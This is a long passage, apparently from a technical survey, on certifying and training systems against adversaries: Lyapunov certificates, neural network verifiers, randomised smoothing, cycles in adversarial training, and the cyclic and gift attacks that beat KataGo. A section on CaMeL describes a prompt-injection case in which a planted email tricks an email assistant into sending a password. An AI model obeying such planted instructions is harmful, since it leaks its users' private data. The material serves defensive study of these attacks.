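2. The falsifier asks a solver called dReal whether any state in the region satisfies $\lVert x\rVert^2\ge\varepsilon$ together with either $V(x)\le 0$ or $\dot V(x)\ge 0$. Such a state would violate the conditions.
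3. If dReal returns a state, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again.
4. If dReal reports that there is no such state, the loop ends, and $V$ is the certificate.

The last step is a proof because dReal is always correct when it reports that no violation exists. It can err only when it returns a state, which may be a false alarm because it may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the question. A false alarm takes some time but otherwise just gives the learner one more example. The gradient attacks on image classifiers err in the opposite direction. The breaches they find are real, but they can miss some, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no breach exists.

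This also means nobody has to trust the learner. *Neural Lyapunov Control* starts the controller from a standard engineering solution and $V$ from random numbers. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar loop and adds random points near each counterexample to speed up learning. These choices affect whether and how soon the loop ends, but the proof depends only on the solver's final answer. If the learner can't represent any controller that would balance the system, the loop runs forever.

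For the pendulum, the proof covers states up to a distance of 6 from the balance point, except for a small ball around that point, where the solver would run into rounding problems. The ball has a radius of 0.2 for the $\varepsilon$ that Chang and colleagues report, and they regard disturbances that small as physically insignificant. For two harder systems, a hovering fan and a two-link robot, they also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble, so dReal proved only the relaxed conditions.

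The systems were small, with two to six state variables. The solver's task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Falsification took more than 700 times as long for the two-link robot (four state variables) as for the pendulum (two). Building some of the conditions into the network can reduce the work. *PolarNet* (2026) lists several methods whose networks make $V$ positive by construction, so a solver doesn't need to search for violations of that condition.

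The proof also assumes equations of motion that a real pendulum may not follow exactly. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, extend the approach to systems whose equations are unknown. They train one network to predict the motion and another to find the controller and $V$, and a solver then checks the conditions. Such a guarantee has to allow for the difference between the learned equations and the true ones.

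### Bounding a neural network

Bound propagation is a common way to check an image classifier against every allowed change to an image at once. It goes through the network layer by layer and computes limits on each internal value that hold for all of those changes. If the limits on the output rule out every wrong label, the image is certified against those changes.

In one tiny network, the attacker can set the input $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, and its output is $y=1.5-h_1-h_2$. The classification is right as long as $y$ is positive. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$, which is too low to rule out a successful attack. But no attack can succeed, because the two units are never both positive, so the true minimum of $y$ is 0.5.

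Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_2=0$ and $y$ is at least 0.5. If $x$ is at most 0, then $h_1=0$ and $y$ is again at least 0.5. Together, these cases prove that no allowed input causes an error. This technique, called branch and bound, turns a coarse method into a complete verifier for networks built from units like these. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, and its exact minimum is easy to find. But $n$ units can require up to $2^n$ cases, so a verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

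*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an annual contest between neural network verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with limits that are linear functions of the input, which are usually tighter than fixed ranges. Its developers also use it on neural Lyapunov functions.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
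|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| ViT | Image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |

These are the sizes of the problems posed, and the tools do not solve all of them. The number of parameters can also overstate a problem's difficulty. For example, some of the VGGNet16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel.

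The ViT benchmark uses vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models. Its two networks are unusually shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. One has two layers and the other three, and both label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 1/255. The benchmark includes only pictures on which a strong gradient attack failed and which a basic verifier could not easily certify, so a proof, if there is one, takes a stronger verifier.

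A verifier is a program and may have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a breach and another reports safety, the first has to output the breach, and otherwise the safe result is accepted. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists at least a dozen ViT questions as proved safe based on a single tool's result. Under the 2025 rules, such an answer would count as correct unless another tool found a breach.

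SobolBox, one of the 2025 entrants, samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and reports that a network is safe if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound, so SobolBox is not a verifier in the sense used here. It came last of the seven tools.

### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

Bound propagation has to work through the whole network, so it becomes harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture that Cohen and colleagues use, needs only the results of the vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, then no change to the picture smaller than

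$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the outcome. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, it gives

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64.$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them all. A change of size 0.64 could alter one pixel value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each.

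The proof considers every classifier that would have produced the same vote on the original picture, and finds the one that loses the most votes when the picture changes. When there are two labels, this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. After a change of size $r$, it still gives the winning label a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

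In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the vote, and the share can't fall to one half until the change reaches 0.64. These bounds hold for the real classifier, however large or complicated it is. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

Researchers summarise such results as certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% for a radius of 0.5 in 2019. The figure fell to 37% for a radius of 1 and 12% for a radius of 3. The same classifiers labelled 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, respectively, so certification had already reduced their ordinary accuracy.

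Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to estimate the vote for each ImageNet picture from 100,000 noisy copies. Even if all the copies agree, sampling can't show that the winner's true share is exactly 100%. At their error rate of 0.1%, this limits the certified radius to about 1.9 when the noise level is 0.5.

In everyday use, the classifier takes far fewer samples and declines to answer if the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to make it decline with a change just inside the certified radius. The certificate rules out a wrong label but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will answer, which could matter to a system that needs an answer every time.

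### Free text and the design of the system

None of these methods yet covers the email assistant from the opening example. Computing an exact best response requires going through everything the attacker could do, and there are far too many possible emails to go through. Poker also has rules that determine who won, whereas a verifier for the assistant would need a precise definition of a leak that includes passwords in disguised form.

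Certificates for images assume that a small change should not alter the label. Text has no equally natural measure of how small a change is. One added "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a planted instruction may be a whole new paragraph. Large language models also have billions of parameters and produce long replies one word at a time, while the largest network in the 2025 verification benchmarks has 138 million parameters. The sentence classifier in those benchmarks takes only 30 numbers as input, and a proof about a range of those numbers does not show which sentences fall within it.

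Certifying the system around the model is easier than certifying the model itself. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up on using it in companies, explains that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. CaMeL represents the steps of a task as a program in a restricted version of Python. It labels data by its source and checks the labels against a policy before each use of a tool, such as sending an email.

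In the example, the password would carry a label that marks it as private, and the policy would forbid sending private data outside the company. A planted email might still trick the model into trying to send the password, but the system would block the message. This holds for every possible email because the block does not depend on how the model reacts. The system also needs no judge to recognise a disguised password, provided that everything computed from the password inherits its label. An ordinary sandbox offers less protection because it only restricts which services a program can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still send secrets in a plausible email.

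The guarantee depends on the policy, the labels and the program that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that exceptions and other features of Python make it difficult to give strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, if a program crashes before sending an email only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who notices that the email never arrived may learn something about that value. The paper recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security that has bounded loops and explicit conditions.

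Checks on tool use also don't ensure that what the assistant tells its own user is true. A planted email could still lead it to summarise the day's mail wrongly, which breaks no rule about private data. The protection also makes the assistant somewhat less useful, because the policy that protects the password would stop the employee from deliberately sending it to a new contractor. The company could allow exceptions that the employee approves, but then the guarantee would hold only as long as nobody tricks the employee into approving the wrong message.

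## Why can training stop short of a safe equilibrium?

Developers can compute an exact best response or run a complete verifier for few solutions. For the rest, they train an attacker and a defender against each other and hope that the pair settles at a safe equilibrium. Training may never reach one, even if it exists and both sides learn well.

### Winning every round without improving

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose an untrained player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against this player, rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 and scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the best response is to play paper every time. Training then finds the best response to always playing paper, and so on.

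| Player | Strategy | Average score against the player before | Average score against its best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | none | −0.3 |
| 2 | Always paper | +0.3 | −1 |
| 3 | Always scissors | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Always rock | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | Always paper | +1 | −1 |

Every new player beats the one before, which would look like steady progress in a training log, but player 5 is identical to player 2. Every trained player also does worse against its strongest possible opponent than the untrained player does. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to choose each move a third of the time. That strategy doesn't beat anyone on average, so training that rewards only victories over the latest opponent does not favor it.

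Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, which means A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. The email assistant that can inspect either the body or the attachment has the same problem. If its developers retrain it after each successful attack, it will switch between the two forever, and each time they will see it defeat the latest attack.

Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate such cycles from ordinary skill. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average score of player $v$ against player $w$, and let $f(v)$ be $v$'s average score against a whole population of players. Then

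$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)+c(v,w).$$

The difference $f(v)-f(w)$ works like a difference in chess ratings. The remainder $c$ averages to zero for each player, so $v$'s gains from it against some opponents cancel its losses against others. If $c$ is always zero, a player who beats the previous version also has a higher rating. In a population of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, every rating is zero and the outcome of every game depends only on $c$.

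In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues argue that cycles in many real games are widest among players of middling skill and narrow near the top. If so, training against a large and varied set of opponents could get past most of the cycles. But an attacker needs only one strategy that wins, and superhuman Go programs have lost to attackers that amateurs can beat.

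*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested the cycle of attack and retraining in four games, including Pong and StarCraft II. After ten rounds, the cycle had not settled in any of them.

One remedy is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In finite zero-sum games these averages approach an equilibrium, although the latest strategies may keep cycling. The guarantee therefore applies only to the average, but developers usually release the latest network. To play the average, they would have to keep every past version and pick one at random for each game, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

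### Chasing the last attack

Cycles can also occur when the equilibrium requires no randomness. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier that labels an input $x$ as $+1$ or $-1$ by the sign of a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top x$. Given the true label $y$, the features are independent, and feature $i$ has an average of $y\mu_i$. The attacker can shift each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. A feature is robust if $|\mu_i|>\varepsilon$, because the attacker then can't reverse the sign of its average, and non-robust otherwise.

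In each round, the attacker makes the shift that most harms the current classifier, and the defender then finds the best weights for the shifted data. For example, a non-robust feature with $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$ averages 0.01 for the label +1 and −0.01 for the label −1.

1. The defender gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker subtracts 0.02 from it when the label is +1 and adds 0.02 when the label is −1, which turns the averages into −0.01 and 0.01.
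2. In the shifted data, a high value now suggests the label −1, so the defender switches to a negative weight.
3. The attacker reverses the shift, and the averages become 0.03 and −0.03.
4. The defender switches back to a positive weight, and the cycle starts again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign for two rounds in a row. If there are enough such features, the penalty on large weights is strong enough, and some further conditions hold, the weights never converge.

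Yet an equilibrium exists, and the defender's weights there are unique. (Pinot and colleagues found no equilibrium without randomisation, but their attacker was penalised for altering pictures, and this one is not.) At equilibrium, the defender gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The attacker shifts the example feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero for both labels, so the defender gains nothing by using it. Because that weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing from a larger shift. Alternating training does not reach this equilibrium because its attacker always shifts the feature by the full 0.02, which overshoots zero and makes the feature informative again, in the opposite direction.

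For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst shift for any set of weights. Balcan and colleagues put this formula into the defender's loss:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w))\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The defender's update now accounts for how the attack will change when the weights change, whereas alternating training treats the last attack as fixed. This version of training provably ignores the non-robust features.

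Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features like the one in the example. The defender trained by alternating classified every unaltered test example correctly, but the attacker could make it fail on all of them. The defender trained by the other method classified 70% of examples correctly with or without an attack. It still fails on the other 30%, so it is robust only in the sense that it doesn't rely on features the attacker can reverse.

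They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 64/255. After ten rounds, classifiers from alternating training were right on about 20% of attacked pictures, and those from the other method on about 80%. Alternating training did about as well as the other method when the defender took one gradient step per round. With two steps its accuracy under attack was 10 points lower, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. More steps bring the defender closer to a best response to the current attack, which in this experiment made the classifier less secure.

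The theorem assumes that both sides find exact best responses in every round, but in practical training they don't. It also covers only linear classifiers with independent features. No formula gives the worst shift for neural networks, so the fix does not directly apply to them.

### An attacker with the wrong goal

Even if training settles, the attacker may have been maximizing the wrong quantity. Each classification is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to a picture usually leaves the error count unchanged, and gradient methods have no slope to follow. Researchers therefore replace the count with a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p$.

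Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that replacing the classification error with a surrogate loss is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it eventually forces the error down, but the attacker can raise the surrogate without raising the error.

Their example uses ten labels. Suppose one allowed change to a picture gives the correct label a probability of 11%, another label 9% and the other eight 10% each. The correct label still wins, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.11\approx 2.2$. A second allowed change gives the correct label 49% and a wrong label 51%. The wrong label now wins, but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly will therefore choose the first change and report failure, even though the second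 would have succeeded.

A guarantee survives the substitution if the worst-case loss is very low, so Robey and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the substitution voids all guarantees on the trained classifier's robustness. If no allowed change can raise the loss on a picture to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the correct label always keeps more than half the probability, and no breach exists. In practice the loss is rarely so low. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the networks Robey and colleagues trained by the usual method were wrong on more than half of the attacked pictures, and every error implies a loss of at least 0.69.

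They propose a different goal for the attacker. For each wrong label $j$, the attacker looks for the change $\eta$ that most increases the margin

$$M_j(\eta)=f_j(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta),$$

where $f_j$ is the score that the network gives label $j$ and $y$ is the correct label. It then keeps the change with the largest margin. A positive margin means that a wrong label has won, so this attacker would pick the second change in the example. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest possible margin is zero or less, no adversarial example exists for that picture. The defender still trains on cross-entropy. Since the two sides now pursue different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum.

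The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum. The actual algorithm, BETA, takes a limited number of gradient steps and can miss it.

In tests, the correction made less difference than the theory might suggest. The most robust network produced during standard training correctly classified 46.7% of pictures attacked with ten steps of projected gradient descent and 43.6% of those attacked with BETA. On the last network from the same run, BETA was no stronger than the standard attack. Training against BETA did prevent a common problem in which robustness peaks and then declines. Under the ten-step attack, the standard network's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 39.9% by the end of training, while the BETA-trained network's fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. At their best points, the two were almost equal under APGD, a stronger attack that neither had trained on, at 44.4% and 44.3%.

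The choice of attacker mattered far more for a network that Robey and colleagues trained against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. By the end of training, it labelled 94.2% of pictures correctly under that attack, 1.5% under the ten-step attack and none under APGD. Developers who tested it only against the one-step attack would have missed its weakness to the other two.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

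Better algorithms might avoid some of these failures, but there are limits on what any algorithm can do in general. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) study games in which each side chooses a list of numbers and the payoff is a smooth function of both lists. Neural network parameters and changes to a picture are both lists of this kind.

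Such a game, like the one with the two warehouse doors, may have no equilibrium without randomisation. In one example from Daskalakis and colleagues, the defender picks $x$ and the attacker picks $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the defender's loss is $(x-y)^2$. The defender wants to match the attacker, who wants to be as far away as possible. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has an approximate equilibrium without randomisation is NP-hard.

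A more modest target is a local min-max point, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. For small enough $\delta$, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method solves all of them quickly. In a typical one, you are given the start of a path in an enormous network of separate paths and must find another end of any path, but you can look up only the points directly before and after any given point. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps.

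They also prove a result that doesn't depend on unproved beliefs about PPAD. To find an approximate local equilibrium, any algorithm that can only look up the payoff function's values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of look-ups exponential in at least one of the number of variables, the required accuracy $1/\varepsilon$, and measures of how steep and how curved the function is. Finding an approximate local minimum takes a number of look-ups roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. With one player, each step can lower the function, which can't fall forever. With two, one player's step can undo the other's, and they may cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

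The original proof applied to games in which one side's choice restricts the other's options. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that with such restrictions, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each side's choice. But standard methods solve bilinear games efficiently when the two sides have separate linear constraints. Adversarial training has separate constraints, because the changes an attacker may make to a picture don't depend on the network's parameters.

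More recent work has largely closed this loophole. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) reports that several 2026 papers prove PPAD-hardness with separate constraints when there are many variables. It also shows that even in the smallest case, where each side chooses a single number between 0 and 1, finding an approximate resting point of gradient training is at least as hard as every problem in CLS, a class within PPAD that also has no known fast method. Any deterministic algorithm that can only look up the function's values and gradients needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ look-ups to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so cutting the error by a factor of 100 raises this minimum tenfold.

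These are all worst-case results. They show that no method can be fast on every smooth game, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. But researchers built the hard games for the proofs, and games between real attackers and defenders may be easier. Similarly, checking a neural network for breaches is NP-hard in general, but verifiers succeed on many particular networks. However, Daskalakis and colleagues note that min-max training in practice is often unstable or oscillates, while ordinary minimisation works well.

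An efficient way to find local min-max points would also not certify that a solution is immune to attack. It would only rule out attacks close to the one the attacker already uses, and a quite different attack might still succeed.

### Keeping old opponents

The rock-paper-scissors players went in circles because each of them trained against only the latest opponent. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, keeps the earlier ones:

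1. Each side starts with a short list of strategies.
2. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game in which both sides may use only their lists.
3. Each side computes its best response, from among all possible strategies, to the other side's equilibrium mixture.
4. If neither response improves on the equilibrium, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new responses to the lists and returns to step 2.

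If both lists start with rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper available, both sides play paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. No response beats this mixture on average, so the algorithm stops.

It also measures its own progress. Let $a_k$ and $d_k$ be the attacker's and defender's mixtures in round $k$, and let $u$ be the probability of a breach, as before. The value of the full game $v$ must satisfy

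$$\min_d u(a_k,d)\ \le\ v\ \le\ \max_a u(a,d_k).$$

Step 3 computes both ends of this range. The right-hand side is the current defender's worst-case breach rate, so a value of zero certifies the defender.

This works only if the best responses are exact. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) extended the method to games too large for computing exact best responses, and called their version policy-space response oracles. It trains each new response by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results but may not find the best strategy. Suppose that both sides in the example have learned rock and paper, but the learner fails to discover scissors. The algorithm would stop and report that always playing paper is an equilibrium, although scissors beats it every time. With a trained attacker, the computed upper end of the range is too low by the amount that attacker falls short of the best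 possible attack.

AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used a related approach on a large scale. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) trained it in a league that kept frozen copies of past players. The main agents played one another and past players, with more games against those they tended to lose to. Other agents, called exploiters, did not have to play well in general. Some looked for weaknesses in the current main agents and others in the whole league. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. The exploiters made the search for weaknesses much broader, but they were learners too, so a weakness none of them found could remain.

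### A proposed lower bound

Guo and colleagues go further and claim a provable guarantee against an attacker who trains an opponent to beat a frozen game-playing policy. Their method, PATROL, trains several policies for each side. In each round, every policy trains against the strongest opponent in the other side's pool. They state that training converges to an approximate equilibrium, so no opponent can push the final policy's expected score more than a small amount below its equilibrium score.

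The theorem applies to zero-sum games in which both players move at the same time. Guo and colleagues say the guarantee does not hold for games with alternating turns, such as Go and poker. The guarantee also requires a smooth expected-score function, a learning rate within certain bounds and an accurate estimate of the score. Halving the estimate's error takes about four times as many practice games.

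The proof's hardest condition to meet is that the pool must be large enough to contain the strongest possible opponent, which amounts to assuming that the attacker's gap is zero. In the experiments, each side had only two policies.

The proof also seems to have a flaw. Guo and colleagues say that the result covers scores that are neither convex nor concave, but one step requires an inequality between the current policy and the equilibrium policy. The inequality would hold for a concave score, but they derive it from a bound on a single training step, which does not imply it. Also, no method can converge to an equilibrium in a game like $(x-y)^2$, because it has none.

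One of Guo and colleagues' test games shows what can go wrong. One side chooses $x$ to minimise $x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2$, the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, and both numbers must lie between −50 and 50. Guo and colleagues list $x=6$, $y=0$ as the equilibrium and report that PATROL finds it. The function equals −108 there, and small changes to $x$ make it larger. But if the first side moves to $x=-50$ while $y$ stays at 0, the function falls to −147,500, so the listed point is only a local min-max point.

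In practice, attackers trained against PATROL's policies won less often than attackers trained against ordinary self-play policies in most of six larger games, including simulated robot contests and StarCraft II. The difference was small in a wrestling game between four-legged robots. PATROL took about 1.8 times as long to train as self-play. Guo and colleagues used two established methods to train most of these attackers, and neither produced a stronger opponent than the one PATROL had trained with.

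Even a valid bound of this kind could be low. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to get past another, the first player's policy won only 24% of games against its training partner. If that pair were an exact equilibrium, it would guarantee only that no opponent could beat the first player in more than 76% of games.

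## Why did superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents?

Most of the failures in the previous section occurred in small games or games that researchers built for a proof. Go is a better test of whether such failures matter in practice, because self-play has produced Go programs that normally play far better than any human.

### A game that favours the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins. White gets 6.5 extra points to compensate for moving second, and the half point prevents draws.

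The rules of Go remove most of the complications of the email assistant. They define the threat model, since an attacker can only place a stone or pass. The judge is a short program that counts the final score without mistakes, and the game is exactly zero-sum. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a Go program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary performance for robustness.

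Researchers can't compute the exact best response to a Go program because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to work through as Johanson and colleagues did for limit poker. They can still approximate it by training an attacker, whose win rate gives a lower bound on the program's worst-case loss rate.

The usual target is KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network proposes moves for a given position and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. KataGo learns by playing against itself and training the network to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win.

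### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but had no access to the network's parameters. The attacker started as a small network with random parameters and at first lost almost every game.

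The attacker's training differed from self-play in three ways. First, the attacker always played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. Third, Wang and colleagues raised the difficulty in stages, starting with early, weak versions of KataGo, moving on to later ones, and then giving the latest version more and more search.

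The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on the official count, and then passed too, which ended the game. KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make it imitate the human custom of agreeing at the end which stones are dead, so that custom doesn't explain the losses, although some people suspected it did.

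The researchers then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions every move except passing loses stones. Another attacker learned to set up such positions and beat the patched program, although it lost to the original.

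Wang and colleagues repeated the main attack against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group. A human can defend easily by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

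This cyclic attack also worked on KataGo without the passing rule. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million. The attacker used only 600. Training the attacker took about 2,200 days of computing on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10%.

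The attacker is still a weak Go player. Human amateurs beat it, even though it beats a program that beats professionals. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Czarnecki and colleagues expected little non-transitivity at such a high level of play.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker had been trained against KataGo and chose its moves based on KataGo's likely replies. Humans can use the attack too, with much more success. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have used the attack against several more programs.

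Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start so large that a human professional who received it would almost never lose. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and that Shin was not confident he could win consistently even with the two stones.

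### What the win rate proves

Go hides nothing from the players, every game ends, and there are no draws. One colour must therefore have a strategy that always wins, although nobody knows which colour or what the strategy is. If both sides play each colour equally often, a perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone, so the value of the game is one half. With an even split of colours, the result at 4,096 visits gives, apart from sampling error,

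$$e(\text{KataGo})\ \ge\ 0.973-0.5\ =\ 0.473.$$

The maximum exploitability is 0.5. By this measure KataGo was almost as exploitable as a program that loses every game, even though its results against other programs and professionals put it near the top of every ranking. Its self-play record could not have revealed the problem, because a program playing a copy of itself wins half the time regardless of its weaknesses. KataGo's strength against its training opponents put no useful limit on how badly it could lose to others.

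Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Training on known positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, this training had stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the newest KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

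Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for about 1,150 more GPU-days against the updated networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. The attacker still used rings, in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues retrained an attacker further, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the KataGo network of December 2023, which had undergone a year of this training. They also trained a second attacker from an early version that had not yet learned to exploit rings, and it learned a different strategy, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a line of play that relies on taking one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, and Tseng and colleagues consider 64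 visits enough for superhuman play.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then took the retrained attacker from 2023 and trained it against the new network. After 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network, the attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger, more oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

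### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The KataGo team had added positions by hand and only to a tiny share of the games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough version in which the defender played against the attackers. Starting with the original defender and attacker, they repeated two steps nine times. First, the defender trained until its win rate levelled off, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then a new attacker trained against the improved defender.

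In each round, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the current attacker when it used 256 visits. It also kept beating the attackers of earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them. The linear classifier of Balcan and colleagues, by contrast, swung back and forth between two mistakes.

Yet after nine rounds, the last attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every attacker in the series used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human.

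A fairer test uses an attacker that took no part in the rounds. Tseng and colleagues trained one from the early version without rings, and it learned its own cyclic attack. Using 5% of the defender's training compute, it won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits its win rate was 4% and had stopped improving, so the nine rounds made the defender harder to beat at deep search.

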